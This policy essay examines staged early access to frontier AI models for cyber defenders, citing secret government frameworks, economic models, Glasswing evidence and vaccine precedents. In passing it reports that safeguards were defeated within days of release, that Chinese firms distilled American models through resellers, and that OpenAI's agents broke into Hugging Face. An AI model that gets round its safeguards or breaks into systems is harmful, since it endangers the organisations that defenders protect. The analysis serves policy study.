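*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished its preview framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Trump's order provided for classified tests but did not require the rest to be secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Fortune (2026) found that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

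Some of the framework's content leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, one source summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", and the article reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

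Leaving out open-weight models is a large gap, since their release is irreversible. The government may have done so because many of the best ones are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to offer the NSA a preview, but that would not explain leaving out American models.

On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

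The government has been more open about a separate accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are voluntary, and none of them settles who should get a new model first.

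### Restricting a discovery

In early December, the question of who gets access first arose over research results. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the companies told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

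The companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

There is a good case for keeping such findings to a few people at first. An attacker who learns how to break a widely used method could attack everyone who relies on it, and replacing the method can take years. But a discovery is harder to control than a model on a company's own computers. A person who has understood it cannot be made to forget it, and another laboratory's model may find the same weakness. Secrecy is useful only if the people who maintain the affected systems know about the weakness.

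The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and tries to read foreign ones. It could benefit from a weakness that stays secret and unrepaired. The same conflict applies to its early access to models that can hack, although Trump's order provides for limits on how the government uses them.

### Proposals for a permanent system

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that Congress should require every frontier model to pass a safety review before release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. One of the two reviewers Sexton suggests is CAISI, which could consult classified evidence easily but has a budget of only $15 million. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

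The other possibility, proposed in two bills in Congress, is private auditors licensed by the government. They might be quicker and less open to political pressure, but the companies they audit would pay them. As drafted, the bills also fall short of what Sexton wants. Under one of them, the FRONTIER Act, auditors must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model, but nobody has to decide before launch whether a model is safe enough to release.

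The software industry group BSA prefers a voluntary partnership between government, AI developers and security professionals. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals First* proposes that the partnership decide which systems need a phased rollout and which organisations get access first. Applicants would have to show that they are trustworthy, that they have the skill and staff to use the system, and that their work would protect many others. The partnership would explain refusals and say how long each early phase should last.

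BSA also proposes that a system leave the scheme once others of similar ability are widely available and it no longer poses special risks. This is a clearer end point than Anthropic gave for Glasswing, but it depends on which other systems are available, so a phase could end while defenders still had thousands of flaws to fix.

A stricter approach would be to approve models the way governments approve drugs and aircraft. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licensing for frontier models in 2023 and noted that aviation and drug manufacturing already use licensing. A drug company, like a vaccine maker, has to convince the FDA with trial results. An aircraft manufacturer has to show through analysis and flight tests that a design meets published standards. Both can challenge a refusal in court. An AI regulator would presumably examine the results of tests for dangerous abilities and of attempts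 to defeat the model's safeguards.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review by CAISI | CAISI | Independent tests before launch, plus classified information | Not stated, though decisions should be temporary and reversible |
| Mandatory review by private auditors | Auditors assess; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Audits of companies' safety claims and procedures | Not stated |
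| Voluntary partnership | Government, developers and security professionals | Each applicant's trustworthiness, ability and likely impact | Not stated, though refused applicants get an explanation |
| Approval as for drugs or aircraft | A regulator | The developer's tests, judged against legal standards | The developer, in court |

Approval regulation gives the developer the best protection against an arbitrary decision. It would do less for a hospital or volunteer who wanted early access, unless the law gave them a right to appeal too. Approval regulation also needs standards that do not yet exist. Engineers broadly agree on how strong a wing must be, but AI companies have no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Unlike wing designers, they also face opponents who study the test and look for a way around it.

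### Secrecy, favouritism and delay

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders cannot see which criteria the White House's process uses or who benefits. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the NSA's tests might reveal which attacks worry it most and let developers train their models to do badly on them. But this does not justify hiding how to apply for early access or the general grounds for refusal. Nor is there an obvious need to hide every partner's name, since Anthropic published its first eleven. RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out publicly when officials may demand information about a model or test it.

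Favouritism is harder to rule out. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but was treated very differently, and asks whether officials were ready to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. That is only a suspicion, and Amazon's report concerned only Fable 5. But Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake, which would make the government part-owner of a company whose releases it reviews.

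Smaller developers have a different complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that unpublished rules help the large companies that have read them. BSA's public criteria would be an improvement but would not remove the advantage, because they favour organisations with recognised certifications, ample resources and many customers. Big software companies are much more likely to have these than volunteers are. BSA does propose removing cost barriers and supporting work on open-source software.

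Foreign users have the least influence. RUSI warns that the Fable 5 directive showed allies how suddenly they could lose access to a model, which will encourage them to build their own or rely on Chinese open-weight ones. BSA would admit organisations from "like-minded" countries. That would reassure users in Britain or Japan, but might not help those in the many countries whose status is unclear.

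OpenAI objects to government previews mainly because the delay keeps the best tools from defenders as well as attackers. Sexton accepts that a regulator could be slow, since AI companies release models every few months and the FDA can take years. An AI model delayed for as long as the American licence for hepatitis A vaccine would be obsolete by the time it was released. Yet the review of Sol took less than two weeks. A law could set a similar limit and let the developer release the model if the regulator missed it, although a regulator as small as CAISI might then let through models it had not had time to test properly.

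## Does a head start for defenders reduce misuse?

Early access to a powerful model prevents attacks only if defenders finish their work before attackers get an equivalent model. Defenders have to get the model, use it to find software flaws, write fixes, and install them on the machines people use. A delay at any step can waste the time saved earlier.

The backlog from Project Glasswing showed that finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) divides the work between finding and fixing into several stages, each of which takes effort. Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, show what damage it could do, prepare a fix, and get a busy maintainer to look at it. If a model makes the search almost effortless but people still do the rest by hand, repairing a flaw may not take much less work overall.

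A fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's developers, for instance, publish changes to its code before the corrected version reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These attacks do not require a model that is good at finding flaws, since the defenders have already found them. Anyone slow to update may therefore be in more danger just after a fix is published than before.

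### Where the idea came from

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued in 2024 that it gets harder to control who builds advanced AI and how it spreads as the number of developers grows, so society also needs to prepare for capabilities it cannot contain.

The policy researcher Helen Toner turned this into the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner argued that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The best model may always need an enormous computing cluster, but a model that can help a novice attack a power grid will need one only at first, and may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping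 it from everyone would then require ever more intrusive surveillance, as if the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough.

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between when people see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open release, and researchers by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner would use much of this time for work that needs no AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators about the threat and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Toner warned that the buffer could be too short if AI advanced very fast.

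Ee and Kraprayoon coined the related term "differential access" with colleagues in May 2025. It means shaping who can use AI so that defenders have better cyber tools than attackers. For low-risk tools, this could mean promoting them as widely as possible. For riskier tools, it means controlling who gets them, and for the most dangerous, refusing nearly everyone, though some defenders should still benefit. They also proposed a small coalition of AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic set up something very similar a year later.

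An adaptation buffer is easy to confuse with differential access. The buffer is a period of time, and differential access is a way of using it. A company that only restricts its model creates a buffer but provides little differential access.

### How long the lead lasts

The usual measure of defenders' head start is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since attackers can run open-weight models without being monitored. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

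The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises testing specific hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute trusted the second comparison less because it used only a few networks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

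On 16 October, Epoch AI published a newer, slightly longer estimate that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. In May it had found a gap of four months on a broader measure of ability, so open-weight models seem to lag more in hacking than in general ability.

If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early October and early November. That projection is shaky because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps the UK institute had seen, and the institute warned that its results did not predict when open-weight models would make the same leap. On a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to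 The Decoder.

The lag is also only a rough guide to the head start. Defenders can begin before a public announcement, and Glasswing's first partners began several weeks before theirs. Attackers can catch up before an open-weight model is available by stealing a closed one, defeating its safeguards or buying access from someone who has it. Internet Governance Project (2026) reported that Anthropic expected equivalent capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, a wide range for planning repairs.

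A model's price matters as well as its skill. One long attack on a simulated network cost the UK institute's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker with a cheaper but slightly worse model can compensate by trying many more targets.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. So when open-weight models catch up, defenders left out of the closed programmes also benefit, although at the same time as attackers.

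### A bank, an attacker and a deadline

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model to examine when a head start is worth having. In the modeled scenario, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker can give the bank the AI model first, so that it has time to find and repair flaws before the attack begins, and can also decide how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

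Liability matters because early access does not guarantee that defenders will use it. If customers bear most of the losses from a breach, a bank has little reason to spend much on repairs during the head start. Making the bank pay for more of the harm gives it a stronger reason.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even with a defensive window, because attackers respond to repairs they expect. If a bank removes half its remaining flaws every month, an attacker who waits a month will have only half as many left to find. An attacker loses less by waiting if the bank repairs slowly. Faster repair therefore leads attackers to search harder before the flaws are removed.

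This can make extra defence wasteful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that heavier liability makes the bank spend another $10 million on repairs. If the attacker carried on as before, expected losses might fall by $15 million, and the spending would be worthwhile. If the attacker hurried, expected losses might fall by only $8 million, so the bank would be safer but would have spent more than it saved.

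An attacker who does not yet have the model cannot hurry in this way. A longer window therefore strengthens the case for making the bank liable, and full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a longer window also keeps everyone else waiting for a useful model. Gans finds that a shorter window with partial liability can be better when that delay does enough harm.

Choosing the exclusive window and the liability together leads to one of three policies: immediate release when wide access is very valuable, withholding the model when wide access is worth little compared with the expected harm, and staged access in between. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the best policy in more cases. The exclusive window need not get longer, though, presumably because the bank also works faster.

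The main policy results apply when the bank starts with little exposure to attack, and may not hold for an organisation with thousands of old flaws. Liability also works only if the defender can respond to it. A bank can hire more engineers, but a small hospital that already cannot fill its security jobs might just have to pay for the breach it suffered.

Faster repair makes the attacker hurry in Gans's model but invest less in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), probably because the two models describe repairs at different moments. In Gans's model, the bank removes flaws before the attacker finds them, which gives the attacker a reason to rush. In the other model, faster repair shortens the time an attacker spends inside the system, so breaking in is worth less. When attacks in that model were very cheap, the best plan put all the additional money into response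 and none into finding flaws. This cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. If attackers hurry, defenders may do better to spend some of their head start on removing intruders quickly.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI company as a third player, which has its own economic interests and moves first by committing to a release policy. This is closer to how Anthropic and OpenAI have made these decisions, since no outside policymaker set their early-access windows.

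### Who the wait holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds the possibility that attackers get an equivalent AI model elsewhere during the early-access period. Under that assumption, early access helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get one and before the scheduled public release.

If the deployment time and the attackers' waiting time both follow an exponential distribution, in which an event has the same chance of happening each month if it has not happened already, the chance of finishing in time is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Here μ is the monthly rate of deployment, λ is the monthly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the number of months until public release.

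Suppose attackers need eight months on average to find a substitute for the restricted capability, and the public release comes after six months. A defender who needs four months on average has about a 60% chance of finishing in time, while one who needs 16 months has about a 23% chance. Cancelling the public release would raise these chances only to 67% and 33%, because attackers would still be looking for a substitute. On these numbers, the slower defender would gain much more from working faster than from a later public release.

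The same paper describes how restriction can backfire. Attackers and defenders outside the chosen group both look for substitutes, and if sophisticated attackers find them sooner, restriction gives those attackers an advantage. This seems quite likely in practice, because a skilled criminal group can download an open-weight model and adapt it, while a water company may have to wait for a supplier to sell it a finished product. Restriction works better against opportunists, who attack mainly because a tool is easy to get. A developer therefore needs some idea of which kind of attacker it is trying to delay.

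### An illustrative example with an eight-month lead

An invented example shows how slow installation of fixes affects a head start. Suppose defenders have eight months before attackers get an equivalent model. Every computer system starts with the same number of flaws, and no new ones appear. Seventy per cent of systems belong to organisations that halve their remaining flaws every two months. The other 30% belong to organisations that take eight months to halve theirs.

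The fast group has time to halve its flaws four times, which leaves 6.25% of them. The slow group halves its flaws once and still has 50%. Across all systems, the share of flaws remaining is 0.7 × 6.25% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 19%. The slow group owns 30% of the systems but has over three-quarters of the remaining flaws.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flaws remaining | Share in the slow group |
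|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19% | 77% |
| Lead of six months instead of eight | 27% | 67% |
| Fast group works twice as fast | 15% | 98% |
| Slow group works twice as fast | 12% | 63% |

Doubling the speed at which the slow group fixes flaws removes more of them than doing the same for the fast group, even though the fast group is more than twice as large. Organisations that are already quick would have fixed most of their flaws without a better model, so it would mostly help them fix the few that remained.

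Counting flaws also makes the slow group look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one. If each system began with ten flaws and each flaw had the same independent chance of repair, about half the systems in the fast group would have none left after eight months, compared with about one in a thousand in the slow group. Doubling the slow group's patching speed would raise its share only to about 6%. Faster patching would give attackers fewer ways in, but most of these organisations would still need backups and a plan for responding to a successful attack.

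The proportions are unknown, and real flaws are not equally dangerous. The example also assumes that fixes exist for everyone to install, which was not true of most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported during Glasswing.

### Hospitals and utilities

The slow group in the example resembles what Ee and Kraprayoon call trailing-edge organisations. These include hospitals, water companies, port authorities and others that run important systems but spend too little on protecting them. They compete with banks for security staff and usually lose. Many depend on old equipment. They also have good reason to be careful with updates, since a bad patch can shut down a working system, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024.

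These organisations survived with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI makes it worthwhile for attackers to go after organisations they used to ignore. Attackers can also adjust more quickly than these organisations. A critic of the open release of dangerous capabilities told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

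Early access to a model would not solve most of these problems, so Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed effort to decide which defenders to help first, turn models into usable tools, and distribute the tools. They compare it to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

Ee and Kraprayoon use "triage" to mean deciding who needs help first. Governments could start with suppliers that serve many customers, such as cloud companies, or with services whose failure would do the most damage, such as power and water. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected electricity grid might be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days. Their priorities also include shared products that many sectors depend on. The four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edges of networks, so attackers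 can get in through the equipment an organisation buys to protect itself.

Translation means turning a general model into something a hospital's technicians can use. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital network where engineers can check whether a patch breaks something without putting patients at risk. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build for customers they now tend to ignore.

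Distribution depends mostly on having skilled people to help. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside organisations that cannot afford their own, perhaps through a national service programme. US vaccine policy had a similar gap, because risk-based advice never reached many of the adults who later fell ill in the hepatitis A outbreaks.

The argument for helping the slow group is strong, but it involves a trade-off that Ee and Kraprayoon do not settle. Engineers sent to hundreds of hospitals cannot also help the maintainers of a library that all those hospitals use. One repair by a maintainer could protect every hospital, provided that each one installs it. In the worked example, the slow group fails to do this, so funding for shared software and funding for installing it are each worth much less without the other.

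### Early evidence from firms with access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the best available test of Glasswing because it compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not. The treated group is the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic already barred Chinese companies from all its models, so none of these firms could later gain access and contaminate the comparison group.

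Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month in its own products. From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even more. Flaws that the firms' own staff found increased from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, as one would expect if the model was finding them.

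Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from elsewhere. This comparison showed a rise of only about 40%. That estimate is less certain and ends in May, because some of those firms may have received access after that. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the two results differ less than they first appear to.

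Faster discovery did not obviously slow repairs. Glasswing firms took about as long as before to fix the flaws that one large reporting programme sent them. The companies and volunteers who package Linux for users also kept up, with a median delay of one day. However, these measures exclude flaws that have not yet been both fixed and disclosed, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

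Attackers did not seem to exploit the additional flaws. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, mostly because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the whole group. The data can rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate rise or fall.

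In its first months, a successful head start would look roughly like this, but so would a useless one. Attackers had probably prepared many of their exploits before April, and they did not yet have a comparable model. The benefit should appear later, when attackers get one and search for flaws that defenders have already fixed.

Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, changed their behaviour. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. Still, the shift suggests that some of the benefit spread to companies without access, because skilled researchers moved to code that the model had not been used to check.

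### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks using AI became more common in autumn 2026, while developers were still restricting their strongest models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that attackers were using cheap open models or resold access to other models. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

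Reports of data breaches also increased in Japan, but they don't measure attacks exactly, because one break-in at a shared supplier could lead to many reports. On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning about attacks that use AI.

Attacks rose despite seven months of restrictions, but this does not show whether staged access worked, because the autumn reports do not estimate how many attacks there would have been without it. The total might have been higher still if anyone could have used Mythos Preview from April. Reported hepatitis A cases were likewise higher in 1997 than in 1994, before the vaccine was licensed in the United States, but that did not mean the vaccine had failed. The attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models rather than the best restricted ones, which could be a sign that the restrictions worked. Yet the open models were evidently good enough, so keeping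 better ones away may have prevented very little.

The NCSC's remark about ordinary security practice is more informative than the rise in attacks. If known precautions would have stopped nearly every attack, the victims needed existing updates and better-protected accounts rather than a search for unknown flaws in major software. Glasswing was preparing for a somewhat different threat from the one that grew in the autumn, which strengthens the case for helping slow organisations. Attackers may have used familiar methods partly because defenders had removed some of the new openings, although no public evidence shows this.

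Better evidence would come from counting successful attacks on two sets of similar organisations, one with early access and one without, before and after access began. Anthropic's expansion to about 150 organisations in June could have supplied this if someone had recorded the outcomes and found similar organisations without access. When more organisations qualify than a developer can admit at once, the developer could get even better evidence by choosing among them at random. Those left waiting would be a fair comparison group, and they would wait no longer than they do now.

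Even that comparison could mislead in two ways. When Microsoft repairs Windows, it also protects organisations without access, so the difference between the groups would understate the benefit. Attackers might also switch from the protected organisations to the others, much as the independent researchers moved to other companies' code, and the difference would then overstate the benefit. Anyone measuring the benefit would need to track total attacks as well as the difference between the groups.

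Researchers would also need to know which models attackers used, how often people resold access from vetted accounts, and how soon users installed each fix. They could run one useful experiment without any attack data. When an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, they could run it on copies of important software from before April 2026 and on the repaired versions. If defenders had not gone first, attackers could probably have used the flaws that the model finds only in the old copies.

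### Biology needs more than a few months

An eight-month lead can be useful in cybersecurity because maintainers can sometimes repair a serious flaw in two weeks. Vaccines and drugs take far longer. The first European licences for hepatitis A vaccine came 13 years after researchers reported growing the virus in laboratory cells. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's identification, but they had enormous funding and built on much earlier research, and health services then had to make and deliver billions of doses. An AI model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it on volunteers and manufacture it.

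A software patch also removes a particular weakness for everyone who installs it, whereas a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a group of closely related ones. Defenders with early access to a model cannot use it to find and patch every weakness in the human body before attackers get the same model. They may not know which pathogen to prepare for until someone has released it.

Toner suggests measures that would help against many pathogens, such as stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and building systems that detect outbreaks early. Most of these do not require giving anyone early access to a dangerous model, so defenders can start on them as soon as researchers see the capability coming. Toner thought this point had already arrived for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the verge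 of doing so.

The length of the lead is also less certain in biology, because the UK institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, and its testers warned against applying it to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models, so a dangerous open-weight model might have few safeguards even before anyone tried to remove them. If vaccines take years and open-weight models follow within months, a developer that restricts a biological capability cannot assume the danger will have passed when the head start ends.

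## Where the vaccine precedent holds for AI and where it fails

A precedent is useful only if the new case shares the features that made the old one work. To treat the hepatitis A rollout as a model for releasing AI, one has to accept something like these seven premises:

1. The product stays the same from one phase to the next.
2. What happens to early recipients predicts what will happen with later ones.
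3. Each person's use of the product benefits other people.
4. Whoever runs the rollout can control the supply.
5. The threat does not react to the rollout.
6. Someone counts the outcomes.
7. A body other than the maker decides when to widen access.

Even the vaccine did not satisfy all of these perfectly. Where AI falls short, developers or governments can sometimes make up the difference.

### A product that changes between phases

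An AI model can become more capable without getting a new name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the stronger version.

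With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would show a gap like that by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that large jumps in ability do not always require a new release.

A model's score also depends on how much computing power it gets during the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much higher token limits than usual on several kinds of task. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics, although that test had only 12 problems. Nearly doubling the limit on a software engineering test added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. The models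 were told when they had succeeded, which is similar to a real attack because an attacker can often tell whether an exploit has worked.

Customers can also add training and tools to a model, so a developer that tests it once, with a modest computing budget, may approve the first phase based on results that no longer apply by the second.

But vaccines change too, and regulators have a system for handling the changes. By 1999 SmithKline Beecham had replaced the original three-injection children's course of Havrix with two injections, each twice as strong. eCFR's *Changes to an approved application*, a section of the US federal regulations, sorts changes by how much harm they could do. A manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before it distributes a vaccine made with a major change, such as a new cell line or a new way of inactivating the virus. For a moderate change, it usually notifies the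 FDA and waits 30 days before distributing the vaccine, and it lists minor changes in an annual report. The manufacturer can also agree with the FDA in advance on how it will test a type of change, which may make later reviews quicker.

AI developers could adopt a similar system. Further training or weaker safeguards would require a full set of new tests and a new decision about who gets the model. A larger computing allowance or a new tool would require fewer tests, and a redesigned app would only need a mention in the annual report. Some AI rules already include part of this system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for a complete risk assessment before both a new release and a significant update. A California law also covers "substantially modified" models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts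 AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Unlike a vaccine, a model can become more capable after it is sold, because customers can give it more computing power or better tools. Developers therefore need to test it with computing power and tools at least equal to what a determined attacker could afford.

Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued for three years, the time between ACIP's first and second recommendations, the tasks would become about 200 times as long.

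### What 3,000 well-behaved users can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model to 3,000 vetted users and none misuses it. If each user had the same independent probability *p* of misusing it, the chance of no misuse would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: if nothing happens among *n* people, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

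The rule of three also works for vaccines. If none of the 26,000 people in the Havrix trials had a particular side effect, its true rate was probably below 1 in 8,700.

A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a dangerous model, because a million similar users could still include up to 1,000 misusers. The limit also holds only if the developer notices every case. If the developer would notice only one misuser in five, the limit rises to 0.5%.

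The larger problem is that the public differs from the vetted users. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 500 ordinary customers would misuse the model and that vetting keeps out 95% of them. About one in 10,000 approved users would then misuse it, and a group of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of containing no misusers. The developer would probably see no misuse, but this would mostly be evidence that the vetting worked. If the developer then opened the model to a million ordinary customers, about 2,000 of them would misuse it.

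Vaccine researchers had a milder version of this problem. Results from older children did not settle how to vaccinate babies, because their mothers' antibodies could weaken their response to the vaccine. But researchers could study babies directly, whereas an AI developer cannot realistically recruit criminals for a trial.

Skilled testers can partly stand in for attackers. Amazon's researchers, who had no intention of attacking anyone, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its public release. Such testing shows what a determined person could do, but not how many people will try. To learn that, a developer could admit 3,000 ordinary customers at random and watch them closely before opening the model to everyone. The 0.1% limit would then apply to the public, although people planning an attack might wait until monitoring loosened.

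Early users reveal more about faults in the model itself, such as deleting files, and the vaccine is a good precedent for finding those faults.

### Benefits and dangers to other people

Through herd immunity, the hepatitis A vaccine also helped protect people who never received it. R0 is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each patient infects R0 × (1 − *v*) others on average. An outbreak shrinks once this number is below one, or when *v* is greater than 1 − 1/R0.

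If R0 were 3, for example, the herd immunity threshold would be 67%. With 40% of people immune, each patient would infect 1.8 others instead of 3, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

In the communities where vaccination campaigns ended hepatitis A outbreaks, 65% to 80% of children had typically received a first dose. That range matches the herd immunity threshold for an R0 of roughly 3 to 5, but it can't be used to estimate R0, because coverage may have been higher than necessary, people do not mix evenly, and immunity varied widely with age. In a national survey that CDC cited in 1999, 9% of children aged 6 to 11 had antibodies to the virus, compared with 75% of people over 70. Few children were immune and they passed the virus to everyone else, which helps explain why vaccinating them was so effective.

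Some defensive uses of AI have a similar effect. If malicious code spreads by itself between computers, every patched computer slows it down. When a maintainer uses a model to fix a flaw in shared software, everyone who installs the fix benefits without using the model.

Vaccinating more people makes unvaccinated people safer, but giving more people access to the model itself can endanger even those who have never used AI. If one user in 10,000 wants to attack someone, 100,000 users would include ten attackers, and a million would include 100. The other users do nothing to stop them unless some are repairing the software under attack.

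A supporter of wide release could answer that honest users will repair enough to outweigh the attacks. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more in the long run, and they may be right, but this depends on people finishing the repairs, which was the weak point of Project Glasswing. The vaccine comparison therefore applies better to a finished patch than to the model that helped write it. A developer can distribute patches as widely as possible while restricting the functions that write attack code.

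### Copies, thefts and rivals

Officials had little need to control the supply of hepatitis A vaccine, because a dose protects one person and nobody can copy it. People outside the recommended groups could still get the vaccine, and Merck's introduction of a second vaccine was welcome. The rollout therefore gave officials almost no experience in keeping a product away from people who want it, which is the main purpose of restricting an AI model.

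Distillation is one way around a restriction, because a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers without having the stronger model's weights.

On 8 September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, using resellers that hide where requests come from and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. China rejected the accusations the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported.

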